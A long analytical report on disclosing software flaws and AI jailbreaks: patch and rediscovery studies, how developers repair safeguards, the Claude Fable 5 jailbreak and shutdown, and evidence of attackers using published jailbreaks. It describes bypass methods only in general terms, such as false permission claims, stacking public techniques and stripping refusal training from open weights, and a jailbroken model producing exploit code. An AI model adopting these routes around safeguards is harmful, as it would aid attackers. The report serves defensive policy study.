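Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two colleagues tested whether software makers patch flaws faster once the flaws are public. They combined CERT's records with those of SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and estimated the chance that a maker would release a patch on a given day if it had not already done so. They reported in 2010 that public disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that kept their code private.

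This is a large effect but may not be large enough to justify publishing without warning. If the daily chance of a patch is constant, multiplying it by 2.5 cuts an average wait of 90 days to 36. Publication then reduces total misuse before the repair only if daily misuse rises to less than 2.5 times its earlier level, and in the worked example about jailbreaks it rose tenfold.

A deadline can create the same urgency with less exposure, because most software makers fix the flaw before it expires. According to Project Zero, makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. These figures don't isolate the deadline's effect, because many companies also expanded their security teams in those years.

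### Attacks before and after publication

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to study zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. They took malicious files that antivirus products had linked to known flaws and searched older download records for the same files. If a file had appeared before anyone disclosed the flaw, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

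The search turned up 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Attackers had exploited them in secret for an average of 312 days. Fifteen had affected fewer than 1,000 computers in the sample before disclosure, so a few skilled groups had probably used most of them against chosen targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 as a much larger group began using the flaws. This is roughly what Shevlane and Dafoe would predict for attackers who can apply a technique but could not discover it.

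The upper figure probably exaggerates the change. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards. Antivirus companies often write detection rules for an attack only after they learn of the flaw, which makes later attacks much easier to see. A detection can also mean that the software stopped the attack. Since attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, the study provides little evidence about what happens when an honest researcher publishes one that no attacker knows. Still, even a real tenfold increase would outweigh the faster patching that Arora and Telang measured.

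Keeping a flaw secret until the patch comes out only partly avoids the problem, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In a separate study published in 2006, Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar recorded attacks on honeypots, computers set up as decoys. When a software maker patched a flaw that had not been public, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Users who delay installing such a patch are therefore in more danger after its release than before.

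Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra compared flaws that finders published immediately with flaws they first reported to the maker or a security company. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They write in LSE Business Review that immediate publication made attacks start sooner and spread to more targets, but attacks also ended sooner and the total was about the same. Their earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found a slightly lower total.

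Ransbotham and Mitra infer that immediate publication leads firms to set up defences faster, so attackers move on to other flaws. That is plausible, though the alerts show when attacks stopped but not why. The same number of attacks can also do different amounts of harm, because an attack is more likely to succeed before the flaw is patched. Their results are compatible with those of Bilge and Dumitras, who compared publicity with secrecy, because the flaws Ransbotham and Mitra studied all became public eventually. Their work therefore bears on whether to allow an embargo before publication, and it gives no strong reason to skip one.

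*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that full disclosure had a larger effect on attacks when many flaws were published together. Defenders can test and install only so many patches at once.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Secrecy protects users only until attackers find the flaw themselves. In 2017, two research teams tried to measure how likely that is and got very different answers.

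For the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws unknown to the software's maker. The exploits belonged to a private group that they call BUSBY. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. The exploits stayed usable for an average of 6.9 years.

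In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris collected more than 2,600 flaws, mostly serious ones, from reports submitted to the makers of the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it, which was the case for 195 of the 1,798 Chrome flaws and 77 of the 352 Android flaws. They corrected their first version, published that July, because some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were duplicates that Google's own testing system had filed automatically.

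| Set of flaws | Found again within about three months | Found again within a year |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private stockpile | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from who was looking for flaws. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that one private group already had, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two parties, including a Google employee and an outsider. Private groups often examine code by hand, but many public bug hunters use fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. People who run similar fuzzers on the same browser tend to find the same flaws. Some of the flaws Herr and colleagues counted may also have been impossible to exploit, whereas an exploit developer had put serious effort into every flaw in Ablon and Bogart's data.

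Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is public, so the Chrome and Android figures leave out later rediscoveries. Neither team could count the criminals or intelligence agencies that found a flaw and didn't report it, though that number matters most to someone deciding whether to keep a flaw secret.

These figures support a short embargo over permanent secrecy. RAND estimates that someone else makes fewer than one flaw in a hundred public during a 90-day wait. The rediscovery rate for Android is much higher, but the second finder in those cases also reported the flaw to Google. The risk grows with time, and outsiders found 40% of the flaws over the 14 years of RAND's data.

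### Whether flaws run out

If software contains a nearly endless supply of flaws, and attackers rarely find the same ones as defenders, as low rediscovery rates suggest, then finding and publishing a flaw might do more harm than leaving it alone. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that a flaw cannot cause an intrusion until attackers learn about it, either by finding it themselves or because a well-meaning researcher discloses it.

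Publication reduces expected harm if p × H is greater than D, where p is the chance that attackers would eventually find the flaw on their own, H is the harm they would then do before anyone noticed, and D is the harm that publication causes to people who are slow to patch. If RAND's yearly rate of 5.76% is used as a rough estimate of p, secret attacks would have to do more than 17 times as much harm as the attacks that follow publication. With the 14-year rate of 40%, they would have to do more than two and a half times as much.

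Finding flaws has a further benefit if each repair leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to discover. Rescorla found no clear sign of such a decline in records of past flaws. He could not rule out from his data that people discover flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. Ablon and Bogart also acknowledge that disclosing a flaw protects users only modestly if another usable one almost always exists.

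Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this better in their 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. This let them separate flaws in the original code from those introduced by newer code. Over seven and a half years, the rate at which people reported flaws in the original code fell significantly, but slowly. The median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years. An update to Ozment's 2005 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, accepts that the depletion of flaws began later and went more slowly than he had first estimated.

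Later work on browsers also goes against Rescorla. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery to estimate how hard it was to find flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. It concluded that discovery and patching clearly make flaws harder for attackers to find. So flaws do seem to run out, at least in well-maintained programs, though not quickly enough to make every disclosure worthwhile.

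Rescorla's calculation also leaves out what people learn from a flaw. Ariel Waissbein, a security researcher who debated him on a mailing list in 2004, thought the main benefit came when specialists studied their mistakes and found general solutions. A good example is the buffer overflow, an attack that makes a program write more data than a block of memory can hold and overwrite what lies beside it. A hacker magazine published a famous tutorial on the technique in 1996. Two years later, researchers released StackGuard, which automatically built protection against a common form of the attack into programs, including those with flaws nobody had found.

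### Faster attacks and AI

Most of these studies describe a time when attackers exploited flaws more slowly. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, tracks the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. It reported 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and five days for 2023. Its estimate for 2025 was minus seven days, which means attacks on exploited flaws began, on average, a week before the patch came out. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues exploited flaws, found that about 29% of those it added in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were officially published, up from about 24% the year before.

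These numbers cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, a small minority of all those published. They also do not show that publication has become more dangerous in every case. If attackers were already using a flaw before it became public, they did not learn about it from the publication, and defenders urgently needed the warning. But attackers who wait for an announcement now leave users much less time to install a patch.

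AI shortens that time further. In 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 publicly known flaws. The agents exploited 13 of them with the published descriptions and only one without, so at that level of ability they needed the description for most of the flaws they could exploit.

Newer models need less help finding flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Two decades after Ozment and Schechter's study, OpenBSD's carefully reviewed code still contained undiscovered flaws. Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected defenders. For some unpatched flaws, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, so it could later prove what it had known without revealing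 the flaws in the meantime.

The same tools may make the old rediscovery rates obsolete. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in spring 2026 that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. He was also seeing duplicate reports every day, which was new, as different people found the same bug with similar AI tools. An embargo protects users less when several people can independently find the same flaw in the same week, because some of them may not report it.

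Quick rediscovery and quick attacks favour a shorter deadline for publishing flaws, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, need longer when they receive ten times as many reports. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. AI can also do some of the repairs. In a US government competition that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted and patched 43 of them.

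Researchers have started to announce flaws before describing them. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical description. The team wanted companies that build on other people's software to prepare for a patch sooner. Google's AI bug-hunting project, Big Sleep, joined the trial.

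### What made disclosure work

Publishing flaws has helped software security most when the report identified a specific flaw, the maker could fix it completely, and the fix reached users automatically. Each of these conditions sometimes fails, and publishing then helps less.

A software flaw usually has a definite location. The maker can reproduce it, correct the faulty code and test whether the attack still works. Public catalogues give each flaw its own number, so a customer can find out whether a product contains it. Herr's team relied on this precision when it checked Chrome's records by hand, rejecting one supposed rediscovery because nobody could reproduce the problem and another because the fault lay in different software.

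A good patch stops the attack on every updated copy, but software makers sometimes block only the example they received. Project Zero examined 18 zero-day flaws exploited in the first half of 2022 and found that at least nine were variants of flaws already patched. Better patches would have prevented them. In such cases, attackers can learn from the published flaw where to look for the next one.

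Even a complete patch protects only the people who install it. Chrome updates itself, usually within days, but in May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers that lacked Microsoft's patch, including many in British hospitals. The worm used a flaw that the NSA had kept secret for years and then lost control of. Microsoft had released the patch in March, a month before a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code. Some products will never get an update. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in software that its maker has abandoned "immortal", and publishing one leaves the owner with little choice but to disconnect the product or replace it.

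## How is a broken safeguard repaired, and does the repair last?

Unlike most software flaws, the weakness a jailbreak exploits has no specific location where a developer can fix it. Refusal training and classifiers both depend on millions or billions of numerical parameters that are set automatically during training, and nobody can pick out the few that let a particular prompt through. Developers therefore repair safeguards indirectly, by blocking the offending text, training on new examples, or catching the people who use the technique. Some of these repairs take less than a day, but it is hard to know when they are complete.

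### Ways to respond to a jailbreak

| Response | Typical time | What it stops | Main cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block known text | Hours | The reported prompt and close copies | Small, if the filter is narrow |
| Retrain a classifier | A day to several weeks | Many variations of the technique | Blocked requests on nearby subjects |
| Retrain the main model | Months | Harmful answers from the model itself | More refusals in every product that uses the model |
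| Monitor traffic and ban accounts | Begins after misuse | Particular users | Stored conversations and mistaken bans |

The simplest response is a filter that looks for telltale words or patterns. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared such filters with four other defences. The researchers attacked three language models with six established jailbreak techniques, gave each defence one successful example of each technique, and measured how often further attacks succeeded. The filters cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than fifteen. They did much worse against altered versions of the techniques, as one would expect of a defence that matches wording.

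Retraining a classifier worked best. Another language model wrote 1,000 variations on each attack technique, aimed at different harmful requests, and the classifier trained on these and on harmless conversations. Attacks of the kinds it had seen then succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions 93.6% less often. Across both sorts, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time on average, compared with 12% when the classifier trained without the variations. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

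At least one company now does something similar in a live product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a classifier to businesses. When staff confirm that a new jailbreak or an unfamiliar kind of harmful request has got past the classifier, AI agents write about 4,000 training examples, check them, retrain the classifier and test the result. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other one after the system failed twice.

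Half of Sangfor's new examples are harmless, and some closely resemble the harmful ones, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block a whole subject. This can reduce both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones. The original classifier caught 43% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly blocked 18% of harmless requests on the subject. After an update aimed at gambling, it caught 99% and wrongly blocked 1.5%.

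Even a classifier with a very low error rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a classifier that caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly blocking 0.1% of harmless requests. If a service received ten million requests a day and one in 10,000 was a jailbreak, a classifier with those rates would block 997 jailbreaks and about 10,000 harmless requests each day.

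Retraining the main model is the slowest repair. According to Piet and colleagues, it is so expensive that refusal training in deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. The developer can replace a classifier without changing the main model.

A developer can start monitoring for a new attack before anyone understands how it works. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that isolates the suspicious part of a prompt and tests whether it also gets the model to answer other harmful questions. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while their regularly retrained classifier missed 0.2%. But the monitor caught some new kinds of attack that the classifier missed. The developer can then ban the account responsible and add its prompts to the classifier's training data.

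Bans matter because a repaired classifier still fails occasionally. If every attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 53 attempts. A ban after the tenth attempt would reduce that chance to about 12%, unless the attacker opened another account. But monitoring comes too late to prevent the first success, and Peng and colleagues warn that a quick response may not be enough where a single answer could cause great harm.

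Cryptographers usually replace a badly broken algorithm instead of repairing it. The change can take decades, as with SHA-1, but the old attack doesn't work on the new design. A retrained classifier can reach every user of a hosted model within days. But it is the same kind of system trained on more examples, and retraining doesn't rule out another prompt that gets past it.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

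The best-documented repair is Anthropic's response to the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards over the previous month. Government testers, private organisations and the company's own teams had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

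Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, soon found a way past them. Anthropic privately showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she said the researchers had tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got it to identify flaws anyway. In one case it also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

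The report reached the government privately. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone the same day. It complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

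Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The fear was reasonable because, by Anthropic's own account, the model underlying both versions finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept that ability from the public, and someone had found a way past them within three days, so there could easily be other bypasses.

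Critics suspected the government of other motives. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's hostility towards the company and questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the decision. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

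Anthropic's case that the jailbreak was minor rested on tests of other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. The jailbreak therefore gave attackers almost no new ability on these tasks. But the tests covered only the report's examples, most of which were simple flaws. The tests did not measure what a skilled attacker could have done with the same technique on harder targets, where Fable 5's greater ability might have made a difference.

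Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed, in Anthropic's words, that they were "extraordinarily strong".

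On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* noted that a single filter tuned to one technique had ended an 18-day standoff. Anthropic also opened a reporting programme and began drafting its severity scale.

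The 99% figure applies to the specific technique Amazon reported, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it. The company also did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocked, though it acknowledged that the classifier flagged more of them during routine coding and debugging.

Moussouris had predicted this drawback. She told Kahn (2026) that the jailbreak was easy but that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique. In her view, the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because finding flaws, repairing them and testing the repairs is what defenders do every day. After the model returned, she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the classifier was sending ordinary defensive work to a weaker model. She added that most organisations that needed help would never qualify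 for Mythos 5, while attackers could turn to foreign and open-weight models.

The new classifier blocked the technique, so Moussouris was wrong if "fixed" means only that. But she was right about the trade-off. Sangfor's classifier can separate gambling instructions from advice on avoiding gambling because the requests for them differ. A defender and an attacker looking for a flaw in the same program may send identical requests. No classifier can then tell them apart from the text alone, however it is trained, so the developer has to help both, refuse both, or find out who is asking.

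Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to make Fable 5 find software flaws. Within months, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the next version would be allowed to look for flaws, although it would still not write exploits for them. The company expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards.

The biology safeguards changed in the same direction. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define forbidden and permitted content, consulting experts, producing new training data from the revised rules and retraining the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests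 diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%.

### How far a repair reaches

Developers and researchers disagree about how much such repairs achieve. Google expects fixes to take long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. AI security researcher Javier Rando argues in an essay on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that patches leave the underlying vulnerability in place. He sees little scientific value in another paper showing that a small change can defeat a patch, because he considers this well established.

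Sangfor's results give some support to both sides. Ming and colleagues score the classifier out of 100, penalizing both missed threats and wrongly blocked requests. After each of three jailbreak repairs, they tested it on a published attack of the same type that had not been used in training. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on these attacks. So the repairs covered much more than the examples Sangfor had collected, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave would expect.

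But the repairs helped much less against other types of attack. The original classifier scored 58 on the last of the six threats in the study. Five updates aimed at other threats raised this to only 69, and an update aimed at the threat itself then raised it to 97. Each new type of attack needed its own repair, which is roughly what Rando's argument implies. If attackers keep inventing new types, developers will have to keep making repairs indefinitely, even if each one takes only a day.

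None of these tests involved a determined person trying to defeat the repaired system. Peng and colleagues chose the altered techniques themselves, and they acknowledge that attackers who know how a developer responds might design attacks to exploit that response. They also note that attackers have publicly broken some advanced defences within hours of release. The 93.6% reduction against prepared variations could therefore be much smaller against someone who studies the new classifier and keeps trying.

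Repairs also weaken over time if the developer stops updating them. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At the same strict setting, a classifier retrained every week on its own classifications, without new human labels, missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while one left unchanged missed 4%. Retraining worked because the jailbreaks people shared online changed gradually, so the classifier recognised most new ones well enough to learn from them. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or try to evade it.

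Sudden changes are harder to handle. *AdaptiveGuard*, a 2025 paper on classifiers that update after release, tested Meta's classifier Llama Guard on three kinds of jailbreak absent from its training. Llama Guard caught 72% of undisguised harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of those disguised with the three jailbreaks. The paper proposes a system that retrains when it detects unusual prompts. When Ming and colleagues tested that system, it never reacted to two new kinds of harmful content, because the requests looked ordinary, so its monitoring would not have alerted a developer to the weakness.

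Some researchers have retried published jailbreaks on later models. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested a widely shared jailbreak with 100 sensitive questions on the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI had greatly reduced the weakness in GPT-4, which answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, but the share that GPT-3.5 answered fell only from 100% to 96%.

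A larger retest suggests that safeguards have improved over a longer period. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published techniques on 12 models from Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT families, using 60 harmful questions. The techniques generally succeeded less often on newer models. Larger models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than smaller ones, because they could follow complicated instructions that the smaller ones could not. Refusal training therefore has to improve as a model becomes more capable, or a technique that used to fail may begin to work.

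Part of the apparent progress comes from stricter scoring. Huang and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the model understood the harmful question and answered it completely. Of 330 replies in which GPT-4o mini had not plainly refused, fewer than a quarter met that standard. Some techniques did much worse than their inventors had claimed, so a low success rate today doesn't prove that a developer repaired anything. The retest also can't separate a repair aimed at one technique from general improvements in training.

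Old attack techniques can remain useful even if their original form no longer works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of the two researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A developer who only retests published prompts one at a time would miss these combinations.

### How retraining can reopen an old weakness

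A classifier or model uses the same parameters to handle many different requests. Training it on new examples changes those parameters, which can undo something it learned earlier. Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting. Software patches sometimes bring back old bugs too, but a programmer can usually see which parts of the program a patch touches, whereas retraining may alter the response to any prompt.

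For each update, Sangfor starts again from the original base model and trains it on the examples kept from every earlier threat, so the model relearns the old repairs. It also won't release a version whose score on any earlier threat has dropped by more than five points. As a result, the first repair in the study by Ming and colleagues scored 96.7 when it was new and 96.2 after five more updates.

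These precautions protect only against threats in the collection. An update aimed at misinformation lowered the classifier's score from 78 to 71 on one published jailbreak that it had not yet trained against. A developer who had never heard of that jailbreak would not have noticed the change. Repair therefore includes keeping reported jailbreaks after they are fixed and rerunning them after every update.

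Something similar happens to refusal training. In the 2023 comparison of OpenAI's models, the June version of GPT-3.5 answered 8 of the 100 sensitive questions even without a jailbreak, up from 2 in March. The same year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken refusals in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Businesses often train a model further to suit their own work, and may weaken its safeguards without meaning to.

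### One jailbreak, several companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on Vicuna, a freely available model, and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's models and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers suspected that OpenAI's models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

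Companies also build their models in similar ways. They first train them on huge amounts of text, much of it from the same websites, then teach them to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that this method creates two weaknesses. A model's training to be helpful can conflict with its training to refuse, and the model can understand many kinds of request that its refusal training never covered. If they are right, the shared method would explain why jailbreaks spread between models and why blocking one technique leaves room for others.

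Ordinary software products share weaknesses too, but often because they share code. When someone finds a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, its maintainers can write one patch for every product that uses the library. Jailbreaks have no common component to patch. Each company has to reproduce the attack on its own model, collect examples and retrain its own safeguards, and it can't start until someone tells it about the jailbreak. The low success rate on Claude also shows that a jailbreak may work much less well on some models than on others, so a finder can't assume that every company has the problem.

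An embargo that ends when the first company has repaired its safeguard may therefore leave other companies exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the confidentiality terms of some reporting programmes do not clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company about the same jailbreak.

### Copies that nobody can repair

Every repair described so far requires the developer to control the model, and developers do not control downloaded copies of open-weight models. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who have already downloaded the old one can keep it, copy it and run it offline, where the developer cannot monitor their use or ban them.

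A business that offers an open-weight model to customers can add a classifier, and many do. But each business has to install and update its own, and some won't. Someone who runs a private copy for harmful purposes has no reason to install one.

Someone with a copy of an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the refusal training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model therefore gives skilled attackers little that they couldn't get by altering the model. It can still help people who lack the skill or equipment to do that, and the jailbreak will keep working on old copies even if the developer releases a repaired version.

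Open-weight copies also affect the safeguards on hosted models. An attacker can experiment on a downloaded copy for months without anyone seeing the failed attempts, then try only the most promising attacks on a commercial service.

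## Do attackers gain from published jailbreaks?

In the worked example, the harm from publishing a jailbreak depends on how many harmful uses per day the publication adds. No study has measured this number for any published jailbreak. A developer could try to estimate it by comparing how often the technique appears in stored conversations before and after publication. But it would have to separate malicious users from curious ones and estimate how many of the malicious users would have learned the technique elsewhere. Outsiders can't do this because only the developer has the conversations.

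The existing evidence is indirect. It concerns whether malicious users adopt public jailbreaks, whether they would have had something equally good without them, and how much a jailbroken model can help them.

### Jailbreaks in crime and espionage

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes misuse of Google's model Gemini. The jailbreak attempts it covers were basic and relied on publicly available prompts. The team had seen only a "handful", according to Computer Weekly. In one case, a state-backed group pasted public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added requests for code. Gemini supplied a simple conversion script but refused to write the same script in another programming language. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* later described state-backed groups' attempts to get past the safeguards as largely unsuccessful.

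Some serious attackers do try published jailbreaks, although these attackers gained little from them. The count may underrepresent attackers with private techniques, or miss them entirely, because a company can recognise a public prompt much more easily than one it has never seen.

Google's later reports mostly describe people lying to the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported in November that attackers used pretexts such as posing as students. In the cases described in its May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, they often posed as security experts. Attackers can make up such pretexts without reading a research paper. The group had seen no attacker with "breakthrough capabilities" for getting past the core security of the most advanced models.

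Biasini (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* by studying attackers' prompts. His team at Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected logs that attackers had left on their own computers while using coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. The team found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Refusals did little to stop attackers. One switched to an uncensored model, and another had already built tools for flooding websites with traffic by the time a model refused. Careful attackers leave fewer records, so the sample probably overrepresents careless ones.

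A published jailbreak adds almost nothing when attackers can get past safeguards by falsely claiming to have permission, but it could add much more when the safeguards are strong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. But Fable 5 was on general release for only about two of those months, and the company can report only the misuse it detects.

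Criminals were interested in Fable 5. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the security company ZeroFox, describes a Russian-speaking user of a dark-web forum who claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions on security topics the day after its release. He posted a complete jailbreak file with explanations. A user of another forum mentioned cheap jailbreak prompts for sale on Telegram. ZeroFox did not confirm these claims. It found Telegram offers for Claude Opus 4.8 but none for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

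Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* also described an underground market for jailbreaks. Sellers advertised one service as an independent model, but it ran on jailbroken commercial models. Shevlane and Dafoe expected the least capable attackers to gain little from a publication because they can't apply it, but these attackers may still benefit by buying a service from someone who can.

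### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a July 2026 study reporting that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, was training its members to jailbreak AI models. For the study, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign operatives visited the group's camps between 2023 and 2025, supplied laptops, and taught selected commanders to prompt and jailbreak AI models. One session drew around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters.

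Both of the group's main factions then set up AI teams, which ASIS International puts at five to 20 people. The teams used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots for help with explosives, captured weapons and attack plans. Lower-ranking fighters generally had to pass their questions to commanders or the teams. Trained users could ask the foreign trainers for help when a model refused, and they switched to another account when a company blocked one. Account bans are therefore a weak defence against a group with several accounts and outside support.

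These commanders learned jailbreaking in person, much as fighters learn to build bombs. It is unclear where their trainers learned it, but if they learned it from public forums, published jailbreaks reached people who would never have read a forum themselves. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* notes that ISIS has reportedly offered such training since 2023, when jailbreaks that anyone could copy still worked well on leading models.

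Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Some were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remains conventional. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. She also did not test whether the same methods work against the latest safeguards.

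Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in cyberattacks. The forum post that ZeroFox found is consistent with this, although a boast is much weaker evidence than a documented attack.

### Jailbreak-sharing communities

Hobbyists were sharing jailbreaks online well before most academics studied them. In 2023 Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected such prompts in *Do Anything Now*, a study named after a famous family of jailbreaks. According to *Blind Compliance*, they recorded success rates of at least 95% for that family on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At that time, someone who wanted to misuse a leading model only had to find the right web page and copy the text.

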